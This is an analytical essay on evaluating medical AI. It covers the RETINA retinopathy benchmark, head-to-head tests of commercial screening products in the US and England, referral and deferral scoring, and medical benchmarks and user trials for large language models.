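Benchmark code ages quickly. The developers of the 2019 retinal benchmark no longer update it and direct users to Google's collection, according to a notice in GitHub's *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*. Google's collection is better maintained. As of March 2026, its latest change was on 2 February that year, according to OpenTrain's *Uncertainty Baselines*, a web page that tracks the code.

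Installing the collection can still be difficult. On 31 March 2024, a user reported on GitHub that installation failed because it required a specific test version of another package, built in November 2021, that the installer could no longer find. Later changes may have fixed this, but the collection still had no official release in March 2026, so users had no stable version to rely on. Its TensorFlow baselines also need an add-on package that TensorFlow has stopped developing and planned to maintain only minimally until May 2024.

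About 1,570 people had bookmarked the collection on GitHub by March 2026, up from 1,502 in April 2025. Bookmarks are a poor measure of use, because anyone can add one with a click, without spending the days it takes to run RETINA. Google lists 17 papers that have used code from the collection, but at least 15 of them are older than RETINA, so the list is little help in judging RETINA's own influence.

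The clearest case of reuse is Plex, a 2022 Google project that added pretrained vision transformers to RETINA's code and tested them on its tasks. Plex shows that the code can be extended as intended, but it is weak evidence that outsiders can do so, because six of RETINA's nine authors also worked on Plex. Jebeli and colleagues, who did not work on RETINA, cite it as earlier work but wrote their own code, chose their own networks and split the data their own way. RETINA's idea of scoring models by referral has therefore spread further than its software, and results from different groups remain hard to compare directly.

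Open data also influence which diseases researchers study. Jebeli and colleagues counted about 31,000 photographs labelled as retinopathy in the public collections they combined, 7,000 labelled as glaucoma and only 1,150 labelled as macular degeneration. EyePACS supplies 30% of the retinopathy cases. Leibig's team, Filos and colleagues, and Band and colleagues all trained on it, so methods may gradually become fitted to its cameras, patients and grading errors. A researcher who wants to study an eye disease with few public photographs can reuse RETINA's code, but has to find medical advice and prepare the data from scratch.

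## Does a good benchmark score show that a system is safe to deploy?

A good score on a retinopathy benchmark shows that a model did well on that benchmark's photographs. Before a clinic can treat the score as evidence of safety, five more things have to be true:

1. The test photographs resemble those of the clinic's own patients.
2. The grades that count as the right answers are correct.
3. The people who receive the referred cases judge them well.
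4. Staff can act on the program's output, and do.
5. Patients, cameras and software stay much as they were during the test.

RETINA tests part of the first condition by evaluating models on data from a different country than their training data. Most evidence on the other conditions comes from hospitals and screening programmes that have tried commercial products.

### Tests on hospitals' own photographs

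Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven programs on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 American veterans. Every program had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% when measured against the hospitals' original grades, which was lower than earlier studies had suggested. The veterans' hospitals refer patients with even mild retinopathy, which is a harder target than RETINA's.

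The programs did better in Atlanta than in Seattle. Staff in Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils and retook poor photographs. There, 2.5% of visits produced unreadable images, compared with 16.2% in Seattle. A benchmark built from Atlanta's photographs would have overestimated how well the programs worked in Seattle.

Those programs date from 2020 or earlier. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of newer products. Of the 25 companies invited, eight took part. The test covered every screening visit in North East London in 2021 and 2022, with about 1.2 million images from 126,365 people. The programs were intended for triage, in which a program clears patients who show no retinopathy and human graders read the rest. A program could flag a patient for any sign of retinopathy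 or for an unreadable photograph.

England's programme refers patients who have moderate or worse retinopathy, or milder retinopathy with maculopathy (damage at the centre of the retina). The table shows the share of each group that the products flagged.

| Product | All referable disease | Mild disease with maculopathy | Proliferative disease | No retinopathy | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
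| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 94.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

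Mild disease with maculopathy makes up 76% of the referable cases, so the first column mostly reflects that group. All eight products did better on serious disease, flagging between 96.7% and 99.8% of moderate-to-severe cases. OphtAI, the weakest on proliferative disease, missed about 83 of 1,978 cases.

DRISTi and EyeArt leave human graders about the same amount of work, but EyeArt detects 11 percentage points more referable disease. NEC detects half a percentage point more than EyeArt but leaves graders 50% more work. Only Remidio would pass both of the NHS limits that RETINA borrowed, a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%, so a programme that chose by those limits would have picked it even though it misses far more disease than EyeArt. EyeArt fails on specificity partly because it flags most patients whose disease is too mild to need referral, which matters less when a person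 reads every flagged photograph.

### Results for different groups of patients

For moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than 2 points between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation, but the gap reached 7 points for some of the oldest patients. Rudnicka and colleagues call this performance equitable, and the results for serious disease support that description.

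The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of it in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, while EyeArt detected 97.8% and 98.5%. Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi wrongly flagged more of the White patients (54.4% against 37.8%) and EyeArt more of the Black patients (48.1% against 35.8%). A programme therefore has to check the product it means to buy, because fair results from one product are no evidence that another is fair.

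The products also differed on photographs that the human graders had found unreadable. Patients with unreadable photographs need another examination, so a program should flag them. The published figures imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the 5,622 visits in this group and MONA only about 36%. A clinic that used MONA alone would have sent most of these patients home as free of retinopathy.

### What hidden data solve

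The English design avoids several faults of public benchmarks. No company had trained its product on these photographs or could see the human grades, so none could tune a product to the test. The researchers ran all the software themselves in one computing environment. They also included every consecutive visit, whereas a company that tests its own product can leave out poor photographs. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) gives such selection as one reason why companies' own results have differed from those of independent groups.

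Companies could still decline to take part, and 17 of the 25 in England stayed out. In the American test, 18 of 23 stayed out, although Lee and colleagues had promised to keep the products' names secret. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that some companies feared poor results, and that those that joined may have trained their products on similar populations. The eight published results probably make the market look better than it is, and a clinic considering one of the other 17 products can learn nothing about it from them.

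Neither test measured predictive uncertainty. The American programs returned only "refer" or "do not refer", and the English results count only flagged and unflagged patients. These results can't show whether a program is least certain where it is wrong, which RETINA was designed to measure.

### Human grades as the right answers

In North East London, a primary grader reads every photograph. A second grader checks all those with signs of retinopathy but only 10% of the rest. If the primary grader misses disease, usually nobody corrects the record, and a program's correct detection is counted as a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier findings that graders miss 2–4% of referable cases and 11% of mild ones.

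The American researchers checked their grades more thoroughly by having three eye doctors regrade 735 visits without seeing the original grades. Compared with the new grades, the hospitals' graders had a sensitivity of 82% for any retinopathy or an unreadable photograph, but they had missed no readable case of moderate or worse disease. Their errors were therefore mostly about mild disease, where a mistake does the least harm. Errors in the original grades cannot explain why one of the seven programs missed a quarter of the proliferative cases in the same set.

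Rudnicka and colleagues' conclusion that all eight products did as well as or better than primary graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease depends on which of the graders' decisions is counted. The graders marked 95.4% of moderate-to-severe cases as needing referral, and every product beat that figure. But they marked 99.4% as having some retinopathy, which is enough to send the photographs to a second grader. This second figure is the fairer comparison, because a product also had to detect only some retinopathy to flag a patient. By that measure, only NEC, EyeArt and Eyecheckup beat the graders for moderate-to-severe disease, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi beat the graders' 98.4% for proliferative disease. Even this comparison somewhat favours the graders, because their own reading often became the final grade.

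### The specialist can be wrong too

Referral curves leave the cases referred to an expert out of the score, and R-AUC, the score used in the Shifts benchmarks, replaces the model's predictions for those cases with the right answers. Both are therefore calculated as if the expert made no mistakes.

In the earlier example, two models each make 100 errors on 1,000 photographs, and a specialist checks the 200 photographs that each model refers. The first model has 80 of its errors among those 200. A perfect specialist would correct them all, leaving 20 errors and an accuracy of 98%. A specialist who is right 85% of the time would get 30 of the 200 wrong, for a total of 50 errors and an accuracy of 95%. The second model has no errors among the 200 it refers, so the same specialist would raise its total from 100 errors to 130, and the clinic would do better using the model alone.

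An 85% success rate is plausible. In a prospective test in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists who read the photographs detected 84.8% of sight-threatening cases, while the program detected 91.4%. Rudnicka and colleagues examined 5,773 cases of active proliferative disease from two London programmes. Primary graders marked 99.4% of these as referable in patients under 30, but only 91.7% in patients of 75 or over. Older people more often have cataracts and small pupils, which spoil the photograph for both programs and people. A model that correctly reports high uncertainty on such a photograph may be passing it to someone who can't read it either, in which case the patient needs an examination in person.

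A benchmark that scores the model alone also cannot detect how using the model changes people's judgments. People can rely too heavily on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. Macdonald and colleagues discuss a related problem, anchoring, in which a grader who has seen the program's result stays close to it. A program with many false alarms could then lead graders to raise more false alarms too. Hiding the program's result from graders should prevent this, but graders who know that they see only flagged patients may still grade differently. Macdonald and colleagues want trials to measure these effects within the whole screening pathway. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, similarly propose measuring the effect of AI assistance before deployment.

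Learning to defer trains a model to take the expert's weaknesses into account when choosing which cases to refer. It refers the cases where the expert is most likely to improve on the model's answer, whereas ordinary selective prediction refers those where the model is least certain.

| | Model is right | Specialist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | 70% | 60% |
| Faint lesions | 85% | 99% |

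If the clinic refers cases by uncertainty, the specialist sees the blurred photographs and the clinic gets 60 + 85 = 145 of the 200 right. If it refers the faint lesions instead, it gets 70 + 99 = 169 right. To learn this rule, a developer needs records of how the experts answered on many individual cases, which RETINA does not include. The rule can also go out of date when the staff change.

The German company Vara (2026) describes a breast-screening system that decides the mammograms it is very confident about and passes the harder ones to a radiologist. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study of partial automation in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but more women were also called back for further tests. A hospital needs both figures to decide whether to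 deploy such a system, and it can get them only by running the whole screening pathway.

### Deciding which cases to automate

A clinic also has to decide how certain a result must be before staff act on it without review. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose a method for this called SA-ROC, or safety-aware ROC. It has three stages:

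1. The hospital runs the model on its own past cases and works out how reliable positive and negative results are at each score.
2. Clinicians set the reliability they require for each kind of result. This divides the scores into a zone where a positive result is safe to accept, a zone where a negative result is safe to accept, and a "gray zone" between them.
3. The hospital applies the zones to new patients, and people review everyone in the gray zone.

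A larger gray zone leaves more work for people, and a model with a better AUC can have a larger one. Suppose 1,010 women attend screening and 10 have cancer. Model A scores nine of the cancers above every healthy woman, but the tenth above only 100 of the 1,000 healthy women. Model B scores every cancer above exactly 850 healthy women. The AUC is 0.91 for A and 0.85 for B. If the clinic accepts no missed cancers among the women it clears automatically, A can clear 100 women and B can clear 850. If it accepts one missed cancer per 1,000 women cleared, A can clear 1,001 and B still only 850, so A becomes the better choice.

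A comparison of real products gave a similar result. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a comparison of two cancer-screening algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. The one with the better standard scores was less safe under the strictest requirement. *Clinical AI Safety Beyond Accuracy* specifies that the task was mammography and the score was AUC. The comparison shows that a higher-scoring product already on the market can be less safe than a lower-scoring one, but two algorithms are too few to show how often this happens.

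SA-ROC needs local cases with known outcomes, and its zones are least certain where they matter most. In the example, a single cancer determined how many women model A could clear, so a different sample of patients could have given a very different limit. The zones also have to change when disease becomes more or less common, because that changes how reliable a negative result is.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

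An accurate program can still be hard to use. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses in 11 Thai clinics using Google's retinopathy program. It had been more than 90% accurate in earlier testing, and it was meant to give results in minutes where patients had waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading.

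The program rejected photographs below a set standard of quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the images in clinics where nurses often worked in poor light and saw dozens of patients an hour, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

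A reliable model should decline to judge a poor photograph, and doing so would improve its referral curve. But the curve doesn't account for the patient's lost day of work or the shortage of specialists. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes and aimed to screen 60% of them each year. If a program sent a fifth of those screened to a retina specialist, each specialist would receive about 2,700 extra patients a year.

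The team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The model stayed the same, but its refusals became much less of a burden on patients.

The medical news site MDedge reported on an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. A benchmark made from photographs from specialist clinics would not measure this difference.

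A 2026 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, excerpted by the Institut national du cancer (2026), argues that clinics' readiness now limits medical AI more than model performance does. The Thai experience supports the view that readiness is a limit. But the English results count against the view that performance is a smaller one, at least for retinopathy, because commercial products for the same task differed by 15 points in sensitivity and by 57 points in false-alarm rate among patients without retinopathy.

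### Noticing when conditions change

A hospital that replaces its cameras may have no graded photographs from the new ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's performance from its own confidence, without new labels. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. MOVAL first corrects the confidence using labelled data from the original source. It corrects each predicted class separately, because models are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

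One of its corrections subtracts the error in average confidence. Suppose that on the old photographs the model's "healthy" predictions averaged 98% confidence but were right 95% of the time, while its "diseased" predictions averaged 70% confidence but were right 80% of the time. The corrections are −3 points for "healthy" and +10 points for "diseased". On 1,000 new photographs, the model predicts "healthy" 800 times with an average confidence of 90%, and "diseased" 200 times with an average confidence of 65%.

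| Prediction | Number | Corrected confidence | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 87% | 696 | 104 |
| Diseased | 200 | 75% | 150 | 50 |

The estimated accuracy is 846 out of 1,000, or 84.6%. The 104 wrong "healthy" predictions would be missed cases of disease, so the estimated sensitivity is 150 out of 254, or 59%. The hospital would have a strong reason to stop and check, even though nobody has graded any of the new photographs.

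Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks, including skin lesions photographed at different institutions and scans from different machines. The main version averages several corrected confidence scores. On the classification tasks, its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.8 points. That improves on 19.4 but is still too inaccurate to show whether a program meets an 85% standard. The team used different combinations of scores for different tasks, and a hospital without labels could not check which combination suits its own task.

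The method assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way at the new site as at the old one. That relationship changed in RETINA's Country Shift, so an estimate based on American calibration would probably have been far too high for the most confident predictions in India. Li and colleagues say that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under an arbitrary shift, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe.

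If a program detects all of 60 diseased cases, one can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. When the disease is rare, finding 60 cases requires many patients. At the rates found in North East London, a clinic would need about 490 consecutive patients to obtain 60 referable cases and about 6,100 to obtain 60 proliferative ones.

Routine checks have the same limitation. Macdonald and colleagues describe a proposal for human graders to keep checking 10% of the patients whom the program clears. MONA would have cleared about 63 patients with proliferative disease in the two years of the English test. A 10% check would have included about six such patients, or about 13 if the rate of misses had doubled. Staff might take a long time to notice such a change. Macdonald and colleagues suggest checking more than 10% when a program is new, and examining every disagreement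 between the program and the graders.

### The evidence that screening bodies and regulators want

Macdonald and colleagues set out how the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening programmes, would judge the evidence for these products. They describe a portfolio of three kinds of study:

- A large retrospective test compares the program with human graders on past patients, preferably with several products on the same data.
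- A silent trial runs the program alongside the live service, but nobody acts on its output. It can expose problems with software and workflow, and it uses current patients.
- An interventional trial lets the program affect care and compares the screening service with and without it.

The English test belongs to the first kind. Four of its researchers also worked on the committee's paper. RETINA comes before all three because it compares methods on public photographs rather than products on a screening programme's own patients.

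The committee is concerned with how well the whole service performs. In an earlier assessment, for example, two older programs saved money compared with human grading, but fewer patients got the right result because of false alarms. How much harm these false alarms do depends on whether a person rereads the flagged photographs before anyone goes to hospital.

Macdonald and colleagues do not insist on a trial that follows patients until some lose their sight, which would take many years and a very large number of patients. Doctors know how each grade of retinopathy tends to progress, so researchers can model the effect on sight from the changes in detection and referral. This is reasonable for retinopathy, but it would be harder to defend for a disease whose course is less well known. The review *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most studies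 of AI for retinopathy measure diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

Regulators have accepted accuracy as the main evidence, but they have not relied on public benchmarks alone. In April 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, the first program allowed to detect retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. Its main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites and found 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. This is much stronger evidence of how the program performs in primary care than a score on EyePACS would be, though it does not show that fewer patients lost their sight. In transport, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) found that no certification method for machine learning yet existed. Older standards were written for programs whose rules engineers write down, but a neural network learns its rules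 from data.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and requires makers to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. It sets no minimum score, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to guard against automation bias.

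A declared figure is useful only if the buyer knows which patients and threshold it refers to. Rudnicka and colleagues invited only products that had, or were seeking, the same class of European safety mark. Among patients with no retinopathy, one product flagged 4% and another 61%.

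## Do the same design goals work for language models in medicine?

The eye-screening programs that regulators have cleared answer one narrow question. Doctors and patients also ask open questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One example comes from NOHARM, a test of medical advice introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks. She wants to continue the treatment, and her doctor asks whether she can.

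GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was to go ahead with protective drugs and a slower infusion. The first scores higher on the graders' rubric, but another good answer could use quite different words or add a sensible blood test.

RETINA's measure of uncertainty, the entropy of a probability distribution over two labels, does not carry over to free-text answers. A language model can spread its probability over hundreds of phrasings of the same advice, so the entropy can be high even when the model is not uncertain about the medicine. Readers see the model's uncertainty only through what it writes, which may include a hedge, a request for a missing detail or a refusal to answer.

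### Marks for guessing

Exam questions avoid the problem of free text because they have fixed answers. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models now get about 99% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. But a right-or-wrong score ignores uncertainty, as accuracy did in the older tests of image classifiers, and it rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty.

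Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

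This can reverse the ranking of two models over a whole exam. Suppose each model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guesses on the other 40 would be right 30% of the time. One model guesses on those 40 questions and the other abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | Plain score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 72 | 28 | 72 | 44 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

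The general rule is to choose a confidence $t$ below which the model should not answer, and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

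Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used language-model benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A tester could then ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer of them, more accurately, as the threshold rises. The results would be much like a referral curve, and the tester wouldn't need access to the model's internal probabilities.

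The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how many of the confident errors in today's models come from scoring. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would produce some false statements even if their training text contained no mistakes. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which builds language models and so has an interest in blaming the tests.

Some testers already deduct points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions in its factual test correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But when the newer model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 63.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the index that combines them did not change, although a test of accuracy alone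 would have shown an improvement.

The same company's *Healthcare & Medical Index* gives 30% of its weight to accuracy on health questions and only 10% to avoiding false answers. Even so, this weighting may not reward guessing. If the second part measures the share of missed questions on which the model abstained, the model that always guesses in the example above would gain 3.6 points for accuracy and lose 10 for false answers. In about September 2026, the top scores on the index were 61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58 for Claude Fable 5.1.

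### Grading by rubric

For open questions, benchmark builders replace the single right answer with a rubric, a list of things a response should or should not contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. Doctors wrote the rubrics. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A response might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points for suggesting a dangerous dose. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades each response against the criteria, and OpenAI found that its grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched each other.

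HealthBench Professional is a 2026 successor to HealthBench aimed at clinicians' own work. About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) gives a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for the same model outside that product, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI wrote the test and sells the product that scored highest. Bedi and colleagues also criticise the original HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, cautious answers. If HealthBench Professional does the same, doctors may have lost points for being brief.

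NOHARM's rubrics focus on harm. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford in which a primary-care doctor asked a specialist for advice. They chose ten cases in each of ten specialties and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Eight language models then proposed good and bad actions for each case, which the team condensed to 4,249 in total. Three doctors independently rated every action from 1 to 9.

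An action rated 7 or above belongs in the plan, and leaving it out is an error of omission. An action rated 3 or below does not belong in the plan, and recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe potential harm, but an error counts as severe only if all three doctors agree. In the main score, mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a good plan for one patient contains one severe item, one moderate and two mild. A model that recommends everything except the severe item gets three of the four items but only 10/34, or 29%, of the total weight.

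This scoring addresses the complaint that most scores treat a missed cancer and a false alarm alike. But its score for correct recommendations covers only those that match an action in the rubric, so it might not penalize a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models had proposed.

Bedi and colleagues built MedHELM to cover more of what clinicians do. They worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from writing discharge notes to assigning billing codes, and assembled 35 benchmarks to represent them. Twelve of the new benchmarks use hospital records, whereas by their account only 5% of earlier evaluations of language models in medicine used real patient records. Coverage is thin in places, since 15 of the 22 groups of tasks have only one benchmark. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led the published results, which cover models from 2024 and early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones.

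### Can a language model do the grading?

All three benchmarks use language models to grade free text, because doctors could not read every response from every new model. In NOHARM, one Gemini model matches the response to the rubric and another checks the result. Wu and colleagues compared this grader with three doctors on 1,410 judgments. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the doctors, slightly above the 0.784 between the doctors. It was 0.816 when a model from Anthropic did the checking, so the high agreement does not depend on using a Google model to check another Google model's output.

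MedHELM's evidence is weaker. A jury of three language models scores each open-ended response, and its average score agreed with clinicians' scores at 0.47 on a similar scale, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians, but they checked only 56 cases, and the confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 cases that involved writing notes from consultations, the jury agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other (0.31 against 0.46).

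The two graders perform different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. Checking whether a plan includes a urine test is a narrower task than rating a note on a numerical scale. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different language models barely agreed on absolute scores (0.04), although each was consistent with itself. A benchmark with narrow criteria is therefore easier to trust, but someone has to write those criteria for every case.

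### Errors by omission

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound, because the grader often marks an action as missing when a doctor would consider it implied, such as a follow-up visit.

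The team also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. This shows a limit of the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which does not penalize "I don't know". Giving no advice can harm a patient with a serious infection. The rule by Lei and colleagues described earlier, which sets separate penalties for errors and refusals, suits medicine better. The right penalty for refusing depends on who takes over. If the refusal sends the question to a specialist who answers the next day, a day's delay does far less harm than doing nothing.

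Omissions are also the main problem in *MLCR-AA*, Artificial Analysis' test of late-2026 models on long, fragmented medical records. The best accuracy score is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, but the best completeness score is only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5, so accuracy alone would make the task look nearly solved. A response passes only if it is complete and contains no claim that contradicts the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%.

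Longer and more cautious answers can reduce omissions, but they can also lead to unnecessary care. Cortico, a company that sells clinical software, asks models which of 900 synthetic patients need action beyond a routine visit. In Cortico's results, the six best models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases and wrongly escalated 27% to 29% of benign ones. The older GPT-5.2 also missed about 2% of serious cases but escalated 40% of benign ones. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a serious condition, a model that misses 2% of them and escalates 28% of the others would catch 49 serious cases and send 266 other patients for unnecessary tests or referrals.

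In RETINA's test on severe disease, a program that called every eye diseased would have scored 100%. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* explains that Cortico prevents this by requiring the model to name a relevant danger in each serious case, so a model that flags everyone and gives them all the same diagnosis scores zero. However, the patients in Cortico's test are invented, and a vendor ran it.

### When members of the public ask the questions

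These tests all give the model a full written case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an ordinary person has to describe the problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

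The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without the models. Alone, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the group without them.

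The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, many participants did not include the right condition in their answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, so participants had to choose between them without medical knowledge. Some of the gap between the models' suggestions and participants' answers may also come from list length, since participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average and a longer list is more likely to include a right one.

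Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testers, did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the scenarios. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it found a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, clearly more often than people did. It also did well on different scenarios than people did, though ten scenarios are too few to rule out a weak relation between the two sets of results.

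Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old. OpenAI reports a HealthBench score of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning, and GPT-5 has since had many successors. The figure of 34.5% is therefore not an estimate of how well people would do with a model from late 2026, which might ask better questions.

A trial by Wu and colleagues in April 2026 suggests that part of the problem remains. They gave 101 doctors six NOHARM cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Unlike the British public in the earlier trial, the doctors did better with AI than without it. But they still scored below leading models alone, and they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. They exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations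 to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than GPT-5.4. The two trials used different models and different kinds of users, so the new one cannot show which difference made AI helpful.

### Which goals carry over

Benchmarks for language models should still use tasks that people actually perform, but those tasks now have to include the person using the model. A patient decides what to tell a chatbot and may leave out an important symptom, whereas a program that reads retinal photographs receives the whole image. Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on exam questions poorly predicted how well people did when they used it. They recommend tests with real users before any public release. These tests are slow, so a developer could reasonably use rubrics to compare versions of a model and save human trials for the version it intends to release.

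Expert knowledge matters even more for language models, because experts have to supply a rubric, whereas an eye doctor supplied a single grade. NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings for 100 cases. The benchmark's other 1,000 items are variants of those 100, although Fortune (2026) describes all 1,100 as real cases. Results on variants of the same case are strongly correlated. Based on the correlations that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 120 to 180 independent cases.

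Those variants are a substitute for distribution shift, which is hard to define for a language model. RETINA's builders knew their networks had trained on American photographs, but developers of commercial language models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which cases are in-domain. Wu and colleagues instead had specialists choose ten changes for each case, such as an extra item in the patient's history, that should not affect the advice. Every model's performance fell. This is a useful test of stability, but it is more like the artificial blur in older image tests than a move to a new hospital, and all the original cases came from Stanford.

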